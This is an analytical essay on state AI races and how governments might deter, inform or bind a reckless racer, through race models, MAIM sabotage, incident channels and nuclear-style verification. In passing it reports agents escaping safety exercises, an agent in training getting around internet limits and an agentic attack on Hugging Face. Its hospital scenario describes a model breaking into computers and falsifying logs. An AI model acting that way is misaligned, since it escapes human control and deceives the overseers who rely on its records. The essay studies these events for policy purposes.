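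Real races involve many risky tests before anybody wins, and the loser's tests can also go wrong. When Emery-Xu and colleagues changed their model so that the loser could cause disasters too, the overall danger rose. Each state then controlled only part of the danger, so it gained less from being careful and took less care. This version seems closer to AI, where agents have already escaped from safety exercises although nobody has won the race yet.

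They also assumed, by analogy with research on how governments treat casualties in war, that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do. Under that assumption, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. The mathematics shows that one careless government makes its rival less careful, but it cannot show whether the careless government is China's or the United States'.

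### When better safety knowledge makes a race more dangerous

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a race can become more dangerous as engineers learn to control the technology, because a state that was holding back may decide that the technology is now safe enough to use. Economists call this risk compensation.

In one model of a race between two states, both gain knowledge over time, partly by luck, until one understands the technology well enough to use it safely. Before then, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. Once it has learned enough, it can also choose a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster is worse for both states than losing the race.

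In their worked example, one state starts ahead and enmity is 0.3. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster per deployment, both states deploy it immediately. If the chance is clearly above 20 per cent, both wait, and they use the weaker version if the trailing state catches up.

Suppose engineers cut the risk of the powerful version from 22 per cent to 16. Working through the model with the paper's other settings shows that the chance of the race ending in disaster rises from about 4 per cent to about 17. The powerful version is now safer to use, but neither state was using it before the improvement. These figures are best cases, because where the model allowed several outcomes, Stafford and colleagues picked the least risky one.

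Safety research is less likely to backfire when there is greater enmity between states. States that badly want to avoid losing will deploy the powerful version even when it is very dangerous, so making it safer reduces the danger. The improvements that backfire are modest ones made while states are still holding back. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries have hesitated to field for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement might persuade them to go ahead while substantial risks remain. Stafford and colleagues think researchers should sometimes wait to share a result until it reduces the risk by a lot, but they do not conclude that safety research is harmful. Their advice to wait matters for proposals that rivals share safety methods.

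This makes recklessness harder to recognise. A government could fund safety research, point out that its new model is safer than the last, and still expose everyone to more risk than before.

Stafford and colleagues also reached a different result about close races. In the earlier model, a smaller gap always means more danger. In theirs, a laggard that hates to lose and has a fair chance of success with cruder technology will gamble on it. The risk falls if that laggard catches up, because it can get the same power from a version it understands better. A laggard that is very weak or only moderately hostile holds off, and the risk rises if it catches up. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about what a laggard can do. Neither model has been fitted to a real AI programme, so they don't provide a firm reason either to hold a rival back or to help it catch up.

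### An experiment with human players

The models assume that players calculate perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a similar position. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, 44 per cent of them from South Africa.

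Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other person. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

In each round, players also earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

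Players who won or tied after choosing Unsafe risked a "setback", which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Those who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Those who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. Players could see their current risk on the screen in every round.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction in advance that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. They also registered a prediction that people's willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would predict who chose Unsafe, but it did not. After seeing the early results, they added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

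The other findings are more tentative because they come from looking for patterns afterwards. The clearest was that players responded to their opponents. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one version of the analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step behind was associated with about a one-third increase in the odds of an Unsafe choice. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when Fernández Domingos and Han left each player's first-round choice out of the analysis. In a simpler analysis that did not separate rounds by what the players had just done, being behind had no clear association with Unsafe choices, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.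 Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these associations do not show that one round's events caused the next round's choices.

To explain the behaviour, they simulated a population of players who imitate whichever strategies earn most. Choosing Unsafe every time did best when the maximum risk was 10 per cent. At 60 per cent, the best strategy was to start Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90 per cent it was to start Safe and then copy the opponent. The simulation fitted the real players best when it included a lot of random behaviour.

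The experiment is only weak evidence about governments. The players were individuals with a few pounds at stake and no advisers or voters. A setback hurt only the winner, so no player was risking other people's lives, unlike the officials in the hospital case. A government might be more careful than a volunteer because it has more to lose, or less careful because others would bear much of the harm.

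Still, the players knowingly took the risk in more than half of their choices, and their taste for gambling did not explain it. This is at least consistent with the idea that competition can make people act recklessly even if they are not especially reckless. The players' response to opponents also suggests looking at whether a government relaxes its own tests after a rival releases a model without adequate testing.

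### What companies did under pressure in 2026

Companies have tried to resist this pressure by making promises. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) discusses a principle that developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards". In practice, the promises that mattered most were those individual companies made about themselves.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The leader behaves similarly in Armstrong and colleagues'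 model, where a team can prioritize safety without losing the race only when it is far enough ahead.

A few months later, Anthropic and OpenAI, its main American competitor, did stop some of their work. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

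OpenAI paused work again in September, after an agent in training got around a block on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that the company was pausing other training of its most capable models, along with tests and other work in which they used tools (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given.

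In the shelved release, developers held back a model that did badly in its tests, even though competitors were close. This is nearly the reverse of the hospital case, and it is evidence against the claim that a close race forces developers to release whatever they have. The other pauses are weaker evidence. Most lasted weeks, and they followed break-ins or escapes. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down at around the same time, so neither risked losing much ground to the other.

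A company that releases a dangerous model may lose customers or face lawsuits, while a government that presses it to do so may suffer neither. Developers' past pauses were also their own decisions. They show that developers can stop when they want to, but not what would happen if a government wanted them to continue.

### Whether the race between states is real

This argument assumes that states are racing. Sceptics doubt it, and Rendall and colleagues found only thin public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. If the sceptics are right, the model's result changes. When the laggard takes complete precautions whatever the leader does, the leader can do the same and still win, so it would gain nothing by accepting a 60 per cent chance of disaster. This applies to the United States while American laboratories lead, and it would apply to China if Chinese laboratories did.

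A sceptic can also doubt the models' assumption that finishing first brings a large and lasting advantage. If a rival can copy each advance within months, the race may have no end point, and coming first would be worth much less. Emery-Xu and colleagues use "enmity" to mean what a state loses when its rival wins, so enmity would be low for a technology that brings only a small advantage. Their example is a new fighter jet, which they think even bitter rivals would be unlikely to rush at the expense of safety.

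The usual reply is that believing in the race is enough to cause harm. Han and his co-authors wrote in an earlier modelling paper that belief in a race, "whether real or not", may lead people to cut corners on safety. A leader that wrongly thinks its rival will cut corners makes the same calculation as one that is right.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a case from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had learned that it was actually ahead, with 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's four, but it went on to build more than a thousand by 1965. The example shows a state building too many weapons, but it is less informative about whether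 the state tested them too little.

Expert opinion offers some evidence against the sceptics. The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics at 16.6 per cent over the five years to late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. With practical safeguards, their estimate fell below 10 per cent. A financial loss of 100 billion dollars was enough to count as catastrophic, and the question covered races between companies as well as states, so these figures don't show that the experts believed in a race between Washington and Beijing.

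If beliefs are driving the danger, governments could reduce it by checking whether those beliefs are true. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that unfounded hype about rapid progress could add to the risk. Their example was the excitement over language models, because experts in 2023 still thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress since then has made that a poor example, but the warning applies equally to claims about how fast a rival is moving.

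Correcting the belief may not stop the risk-taking once a programme is under way. The American scientists and officials who built the atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who observed that those running the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

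## What other states can do about a reckless racer

Correcting a racer's mistaken beliefs may not slow it down, so governments need other ways to respond. They can threaten the project, help the racer work more safely, or agree to limits that also bind themselves.

### Threatening the project

The best-known proposal for deterrence is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), under which a state that bids for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and expect to survive the reply.

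A state racing to build superintelligence threatens other states whatever its motive. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if the racing state keeps control of the superintelligence, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the AI endangers everyone. Either way, a rival has reason to stop the project without first finding out whether the racer is malicious, reckless or merely overconfident.

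Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses. Spies first find out what the project is doing. Insiders or hackers then quietly sabotage the training so that the finished model performs badly. If that fails, the rival can openly attack the data centre's cooling systems or a nearby power plant. The next step is bombing the data centre, which they think is probably unnecessary, and the last is threatening assets unrelated to AI. They believe states already deter each other this way, because data centres are so easy to sabotage. To keep this deterrence stable, they want governments to explain the ladder to each other in advance and to build large data centres away from cities.

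Adding sabotage to Armstrong and colleagues' race model shows what such a threat has to do. Suppose the laggard considers overtaking by cutting its safety, and the leader would then disable its project with probability q. If sabotage only puts the laggard back in second place, the threat has no effect. The laggard either wins as planned or ends up where it would have been anyway, so it may as well try. Getting caught has to cost it something extra, such as the money it spent on the project. If that extra cost is k, the laggard tries to overtake only when

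(1 − q)(s − D) + q[s(1 − e) − k] > s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s > D/e + qk/[(1 − q)e].

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader could previously sustain a safety level of only 0.4. An even chance of sabotage and an extra cost of 0.1 would let it raise that level to 0.6, cutting the chance of disaster from 60 to 40 per cent.

In this version the leader attacks only a rival that cuts corners. Under MAIM, a bid for dominance triggers the attack, so a careful racer faces the same threat as a careless one. MAIM's threat may discourage racing, but it gives a state that races anyway no reason to take more care. It may even encourage haste, if officials think their project will be safe from attack once it is finished.

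MAIM would not have helped in the hospital case. A commercial release by a country six weeks ahead doesn't look like a bid to dominate the world, and no government would bomb a data centre over it. By the time the model's danger was clear, copies were running elsewhere, and destroying the laboratory would not have stopped them.

### The argument over MAIM

Critics of MAIM have concentrated on its red lines, detection and escalation. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because nobody can say exactly which step in AI development should bring a response, whereas a nuclear attack is easy to recognise. David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, was more sympathetic. In *Refining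 MAIM* (2025) he looked for changes that would make the threat work, and wanted a red line early enough for a rival to act in time.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that deterrence can work without a precise threshold, and that states should watch for AI systems taking over AI research from people, because progress could then become very fast. Automated research is a better threshold than "superintelligence", which nobody will recognise until it exists. But laboratories automate their research gradually, and a government would still have to decide how much automation justified an attack.

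In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that a rival could fail to detect a real breakthrough, particularly one that came from a better method and required no new construction. It could also wrongly conclude that a breakthrough had happened and attack for nothing. Defenders of MAIM reply that the leading projects need enormous data centres and many staff, and that AI companies guard their secrets badly enough for foreign intelligence services to learn a great deal.

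American specialists disagree about what China is trying to build. Beijing says it is concentrating on applications of AI. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described his colleagues' suspicions to the Los Angeles Times, asking whether this was "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) Most of the insiders the newspaper consulted believed Beijing. If Washington can't tell whether such a programme exists, it can't reliably threaten it, and Beijing can't prove that it doesn't have one.

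Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, worry in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that MAIM could lead to escalation. Unlike mutual assured destruction, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM requires a state to strike first, possibly at a nuclear power and on doubtful evidence. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that sabotage can stay limited and secret, and that a frightened government will consider it whether or not anyone has written a theory of it. They seem right about how governments would behave, but that is a better reason to discuss sabotage in advance than to rely on it.

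A state can also deny a rival the advanced chips it needs, which is slower and less likely to start a war.

### Helping the racer to be careful

Under the accident framing, other states respond to signs of a fault by offering knowledge. This can change a racer's incentives if it reduces the time that caution takes. In the hospital case, the engineers wanted four months, but the country was only six weeks ahead. If the rival's engineers had met the same fault and knew how to fix it in five weeks, the officials could have repaired the model and still released it first. But sharing the fix would have helped the country stay ahead, so the rival might have preferred to keep it to itself.

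*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, suggests that verification methods and shared protocols are among the more suitable areas for rivals to work on together without giving away dangerous capabilities or sensitive information. For example, a rival would learn little about how to build a better model from a protocol for testing whether a model falsifies its logs. Shared methods can still backfire if they make a dangerous model just safe enough to tempt both sides to use it, as Stafford and colleagues found.

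Joint testing goes further than sharing a manual. If engineers from both countries test a model and it fails, both governments know, and the officials responsible cannot later claim that nobody told them. This would make recklessness much easier to show, so a government that expects to override warnings has an obvious reason to refuse joint testing.

The United States has already tried informing China about the dangers of AI, with poor results. President Biden's government discussed them with Xi Jinping at Woodside, California, in 2023, and American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024. Four people at the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought that Chinese officials "naturally" saw any American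 proposal for limits as a trap. However, the two countries agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

One model seems to have had more effect than the general warnings. Officials told the newspaper that alarm in both capitals over Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, had led the two governments to explore an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to China in May 2026. The order of events supports this account, though officials on both sides also had an interest in saying they had taken the danger seriously.

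Beijing could give Washington similar warnings. The newspaper noted that China would have a strong argument in talks, because American companies are leading the way towards the most dangerous systems. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, doubted that Chinese officials were as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as they seemed. The newspaper also described Beijing's habit, familiar to American negotiators, of pleading that it is behind and winning concessions. An American official who has seen this may take a sincere Chinese warning as a bargaining move, much as Chinese officials took the American warning in Geneva.

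### A pathogen or a missile

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, objected to the usual model for US-China talks, the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline suits nuclear weapons because a handful of states own them, keep them in known places and control them through a chain of command. Yang pointed out that most AI risk has none of these features.

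His evidence is how models spread. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, Chinese models went from a small minority of the traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. They handled about two-thirds of the traffic from what OpenRouter calls the Global South. One marketplace may not represent the whole industry, but with figures like these it is easy to imagine a Chinese model, run by a company in a third country, damaging computers in a fourth. If Washington then asked Beijing about the incident, Beijing might know nothing about it.

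The title refers to disease control, where governments already have rules for something that crosses borders and may have no culprit. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. It must also share information about unusual events, whatever their origin. A government therefore has the same duty to report a natural outbreak, a laboratory leak or a deliberate release, and can do so without admitting wrongdoing. Under similar rules for AI, the third country in the hospital case would have received a warning, provided the rules covered the model's failures in testing as well as the harm it later did.

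The comparison has limits. Governments sometimes report outbreaks late because they fear travel bans and lost trade, and a racing government also worries that a report will show its rival how capable its model is. Most new diseases appear without anyone choosing to create them, whereas a racing state has chosen to build its model and release it early. The pathogen analogy is therefore more useful for deciding how to warn everyone than for deciding what to do about the government that took the risk.

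### Limits that apply whatever the motive

States can avoid arguing about motive if they agree on a limit and respond to anyone who crosses it. The strictest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt development of more dangerous AI until people knew how to proceed safely. Current, safe applications would stay in use.

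The draft bans anyone from using more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model and requires monitoring of training runs above 10²². Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the ban would begin at roughly a twentieth of that. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in facilities that inspectors could monitor. The draft also prohibits some research, because someone could otherwise use better methods to train a dangerous model without exceeding the limit on computation.

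A limit of this kind changes the racer's incentives by removing its fear that the other side will get ahead. Racing leaves both sides worse off in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so both would gain from an agreement if each could be confident that the other was keeping it.

MIRI's draft agreement allows its members to take protective action against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, so as a last resort it relies on the same kind of threat as MAIM. But its limit on computation provides the clear line that MAIM lacks. Abecassis, who wanted better red lines for MAIM, co-wrote the draft.

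Critics could object that the limit would stop careful developers as well as reckless ones. Scher and colleagues would answer that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence carefully. They concede that progress in AI could make their agreement less effective, and that the political will for it does not exist. Neither the United States nor China looks ready to sign. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If Sullivan is right, Chinese officials would suspect that the agreement was meant to preserve the American lead.

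The draft would also have missed the hospital case if the company had finished training its model before the limit took effect. The dangerous decision in that case was to release a model that had failed its tests. A narrower rule could forbid releasing a model that has broken out of its constraints until its makers can explain why, and it would have applied directly to that decision. Such a rule would let a careful state keep developing AI, but it would leave much more room for argument about which tests count and who runs them.

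### Duties that rise with the danger

A duty to report incidents is less demanding for states than a halt. Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing research institute close to the government, has proposed graded "response levels". Grading would let officials start with what happened and how serious it was, and consider motive later.

American analysts have suggested events that could mark the steps on such a scale. Triolo's trigger, an agent's unauthorised access to internet resources in either country, would rank fairly low. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that the two governments would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson thought both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems. The table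 ranks these events and lists illustrative duties beside them. Neither Liu nor the American analysts proposed this particular scale.

| Level | What has happened | What the government must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model breaks its limits inside a sealed test. | Describe the failure at the next regular meeting. |
| 2 | An agent gets into outside computers without permission. | Notify the other government within a day and hold back the model until engineers find the cause. |
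| 3 | An agent causes serious physical or economic harm. | Share technical details at once and help to stop the damage. |
| 4 | An agent affects nuclear command or similarly critical systems. | Put the leaders in direct contact. |

In the hospital case, the model had already broken into computers and falsified the logs before its release. That is a level 2 event if the computers were outside the laboratory. A month before anyone died, the government would have had to report it and hold the model back, and nobody would have needed to know what the officials intended. If they had released the model anyway, their breach of this requirement would have been easy to describe.

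A racer could exploit grading, because the government whose laboratory caused the incident usually knows most about it and would be tempted to choose the lower level. Triolo also pointed out that before they could share information about serious incidents, both governments would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report them.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI under the Trump administration in New York in September 2026, days before Xi visited Washington. Scott Bessent led the US side, and vice-premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. According to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report by China's state broadcaster (央视新闻), China's Commerce Ministry described it as the two men's first AI dialogue under the existing mechanism for trade talks and said further work would also go through that mechanism.

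Bessent announced part of the result before the leaders met. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), he told an American television channel that both sides had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line" for AI safety incidents, and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months.

The White House published the terms after the summit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, whose next meeting was due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the channel could cover systems much more ordinary than the term suggests. The terms left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to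 tell the other.

Yang wrote that, by several accounts, the channel amounted to an open line between Bessent and He, with no standing technical staff. A Treasury secretary and a vice-premier can reach their leaders quickly, which would matter in an emergency, but they would still need engineers to tell them whether an agent was malfunctioning or attacking. Triolo expected this work to require dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions.

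Running the channel through trade officials also exposes it to trade disputes. The United States tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. A government angry about chips might stop answering calls about AI, as Beijing has sometimes done with military talks. Triolo thought an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, though whether it lasted would depend on how well each side protected the sensitive information it received.

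Military contacts between the United States and China give some idea of what a more developed arrangement looks like. In November 2026, officials from the two countries held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington and another in Shanghai on avoiding unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Even with these regular working groups, the two militaries had made slow progress toward finishing a memorandum on accident prevention, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

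### What the November meeting produced

Bessent raised expectations for the Shenzhen meeting in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the meeting would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

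Independent analysts hoped for less. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be near the limit of what the two countries could achieve together, because China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up. Several experts told VOA that an initial exchange about recent incidents, safety practices and each side's view of the risks would be enough to call November a success.

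Trump and Xi met on 19 November and discussed AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, has one sentence on the subject, which reports Xi as saying that the countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel.

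The next day, Bessent reported a more specific result, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes beyond the 2024 agreement in Peru, which concerned nuclear weapons. However, VOA found that no written statement released after the talks mentioned it. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they had yet to decide which operations counted as major or how much human involvement was enough.

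Trump then announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He said the trouble with superintelligence was that "it may be too super". This was a striking change, because he had argued that regulation would help China win. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

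It is therefore unclear whether the promised November round took place as a separate meeting. The presidents talked about AI, and Bessent was in the room. But the accounts from Xinhua, KJZZ and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describe no separate session of the dialogue, no exchange of incident reports and no agreed threshold for using the channel. Officials may have done some of this privately. They would have another chance in December, when Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

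### Which response the channel embodies

The incident channel mostly treats the problem as one of accidents. It is based on the assumption that something may go wrong that neither government wanted, and that prompt information will stop the other side from mistaking it for an attack. The planned exchange of testing methods is also meant to help with accidents. The published terms do not punish a government for taking risks or require it to take fewer.

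The two governments still use the misuse framing, however. Within days of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington was restricting chips, and Bessent was insisting that American laboratories stay ahead. He saw no conflict between these policies and the military understanding. A Chinese official might see one, because the person Beijing would call about a dangerous incident is also the person whose department wrote the new chip rule, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported.

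To bind states by their conduct, the channel would need a list of events that each government must report, including failures that have not yet hurt anyone. Adopting Triolo's trigger would create such a rule for one kind of event. Without it, the government in the hospital case could use the channel as designed and still wait until patients had died before calling its rival to say that it had intended no attack.

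That call would also have gone to the wrong country, because the hospitals were in a third state, which has no place in an arrangement between Washington and Beijing. Third states have little power to threaten either racer, and the racers may not want their technical help, but third states can press for rules that cover them. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes to win agreement on common AI standards at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which retells a report by Politico. One official involved described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing", and another thought success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Burnham would still need the consent of the United States and China, and few people knew what his pact would contain.

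## What inspectors would have to find out

A pact on AI standards would be worth little if nobody could tell whether Washington and Beijing were keeping it. Outside inspectors would do the checking, and what they looked for would depend on what they suspected. If they were worried about misuse, they would look for a forbidden purpose or a hidden project, such as a data centre missing from the official list. If they were worried about accidents, they would want engineers to tell them candidly what had gone wrong and how they tested and repaired their models. To show that a state had consciously disregarded a serious risk, they would need to know which officials received which warnings, when, and what those officials did next.

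Governments already run one system for detecting secret nuclear weapons programmes and another for making nuclear power plants safer. Neither system was designed to catch an operator who knowingly keeps an unsafe plant running.

### What nuclear inspectors look for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not turning civilian material into bombs. These checks, known as safeguards, follow the template in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). A state keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements. They then report how much material is unaccounted for in each part of a plant, with a margin of error.

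When inspectors find that plutonium is missing, they can't tell from that alone what it was meant for. Nuclear safeguards agreements therefore ask them to detect material diverted to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Carlson (2022) explains in *IAEA safeguards* that without this phrase the agency would have to meet an unrealistic standard of proof, because inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished bomb. The agency's board can report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no material has been diverted to weapons. The board must first give the state a reasonable chance to explain, and in Carlson's view it should act only if diversion is more likely than not. It has found six states in breach: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

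These inspectors could visit a reactor with a broken emergency cooling system and find nothing to report, as long as all its fuel was there. Under the template, they collect only the information they need to track the nuclear material, and they must not unduly interfere with how the plant runs. Only states without nuclear weapons are obliged to accept these agreements, so the obligation has never applied to the United States or China.

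Safety comes under a separate treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), which governments drew up after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The United States and China belong to it. Members must assess each plant's safety throughout its life and keep their regulators separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. The treaty provides for no international inspectors. About every three years, each government reports on its own performance, the others send written questions, and they all meet in Vienna to discuss the answers. The IAEA's *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)* describes this as a "non-coercive peer review mechanism" and credits it with improving safety.

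Most members take the review seriously. According to the *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, 87 of the 98 members attended the meeting in April 2026. Thirteen had sent no national report, and eleven, including China, had sent theirs late. Members had asked one another 5,481 written questions, and only 79 went unanswered. But the reports are hard to compare. In 2010, GAO's *Nuclear Safety*, an audit for the US Congress, found that half of the members that answered its survey thought the lack of performance measures made the treaty less useful.

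A government that knowingly ran an unsafe plant could get through this review fairly easily, because it writes the report itself. Plant operators must report serious incidents to their national regulator, but the same government may be pressing the regulator to keep quiet. The reviewing countries agree on their findings by consensus, in groups that include the country under review, and their debates are confidential. If members disagree about what the treaty requires, they only have to consult each other.

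The treaty even let a government consider the "whole energy context" when choosing a closing date for plants that already existed when the country joined and could not be made safe. This concession is reasonable because a country needs electricity in winter. A government in an AI race would want a similar concession because of its rivalry with other states.

Peer review also depends on members accepting one another's reports. At the April meeting, they disagreed about Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian control. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) rejected Russia's attempt to report on the plant, arguing that a state which neither lawfully owns nor regulates a plant cannot report on it credibly. Ukraine was entitled to report but did not have effective control of the plant.

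### Where the evidence of recklessness would be

For AI, the most useful evidence would be scattered among developers, officials and victims, and much of it would contain information that a state has good reasons to protect.

| Evidence | Who holds it | How someone could fake it | What secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results compared with release dates | The developer and any government testing body | Run easier tests, or backdate a repair | The model's abilities and weaknesses |
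| Overruled objections | Engineers, managers and the officials they warned | Give orders by telephone, destroy memos or write false ones | Government deliberations and intelligence about the rival |
| Staff and computing devoted to safety | Company payroll and data-centre records | Relabel ordinary product work as safety work | Budgets, computing capacity and research plans |
| Unreported incidents | The developer, cloud companies and victims | Delete logs, or describe a break-in as an exercise | Attack methods and holes in the victims' defences |

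Release dates are public and hard to fake, but developers usually keep test results in their own files. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, complain that this leaves safety claims to be checked largely by the companies or by evaluators they hire. Catherine Thorbecke's Korea Times column *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results alongside any release in the past year. The other five may have run tests without publishing the results, but outsiders have no test dates to compare with the release dates.

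Developers could make backdating harder, without revealing their results, by having engineers file a hash of every test report with an outside body on the day they write the report. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. It changes if anyone alters the document, and nobody can read the document from it. Inspectors could later check a report against its hash to confirm that they were reading the original, but they still could not tell whether the engineers had left out an embarrassing report.

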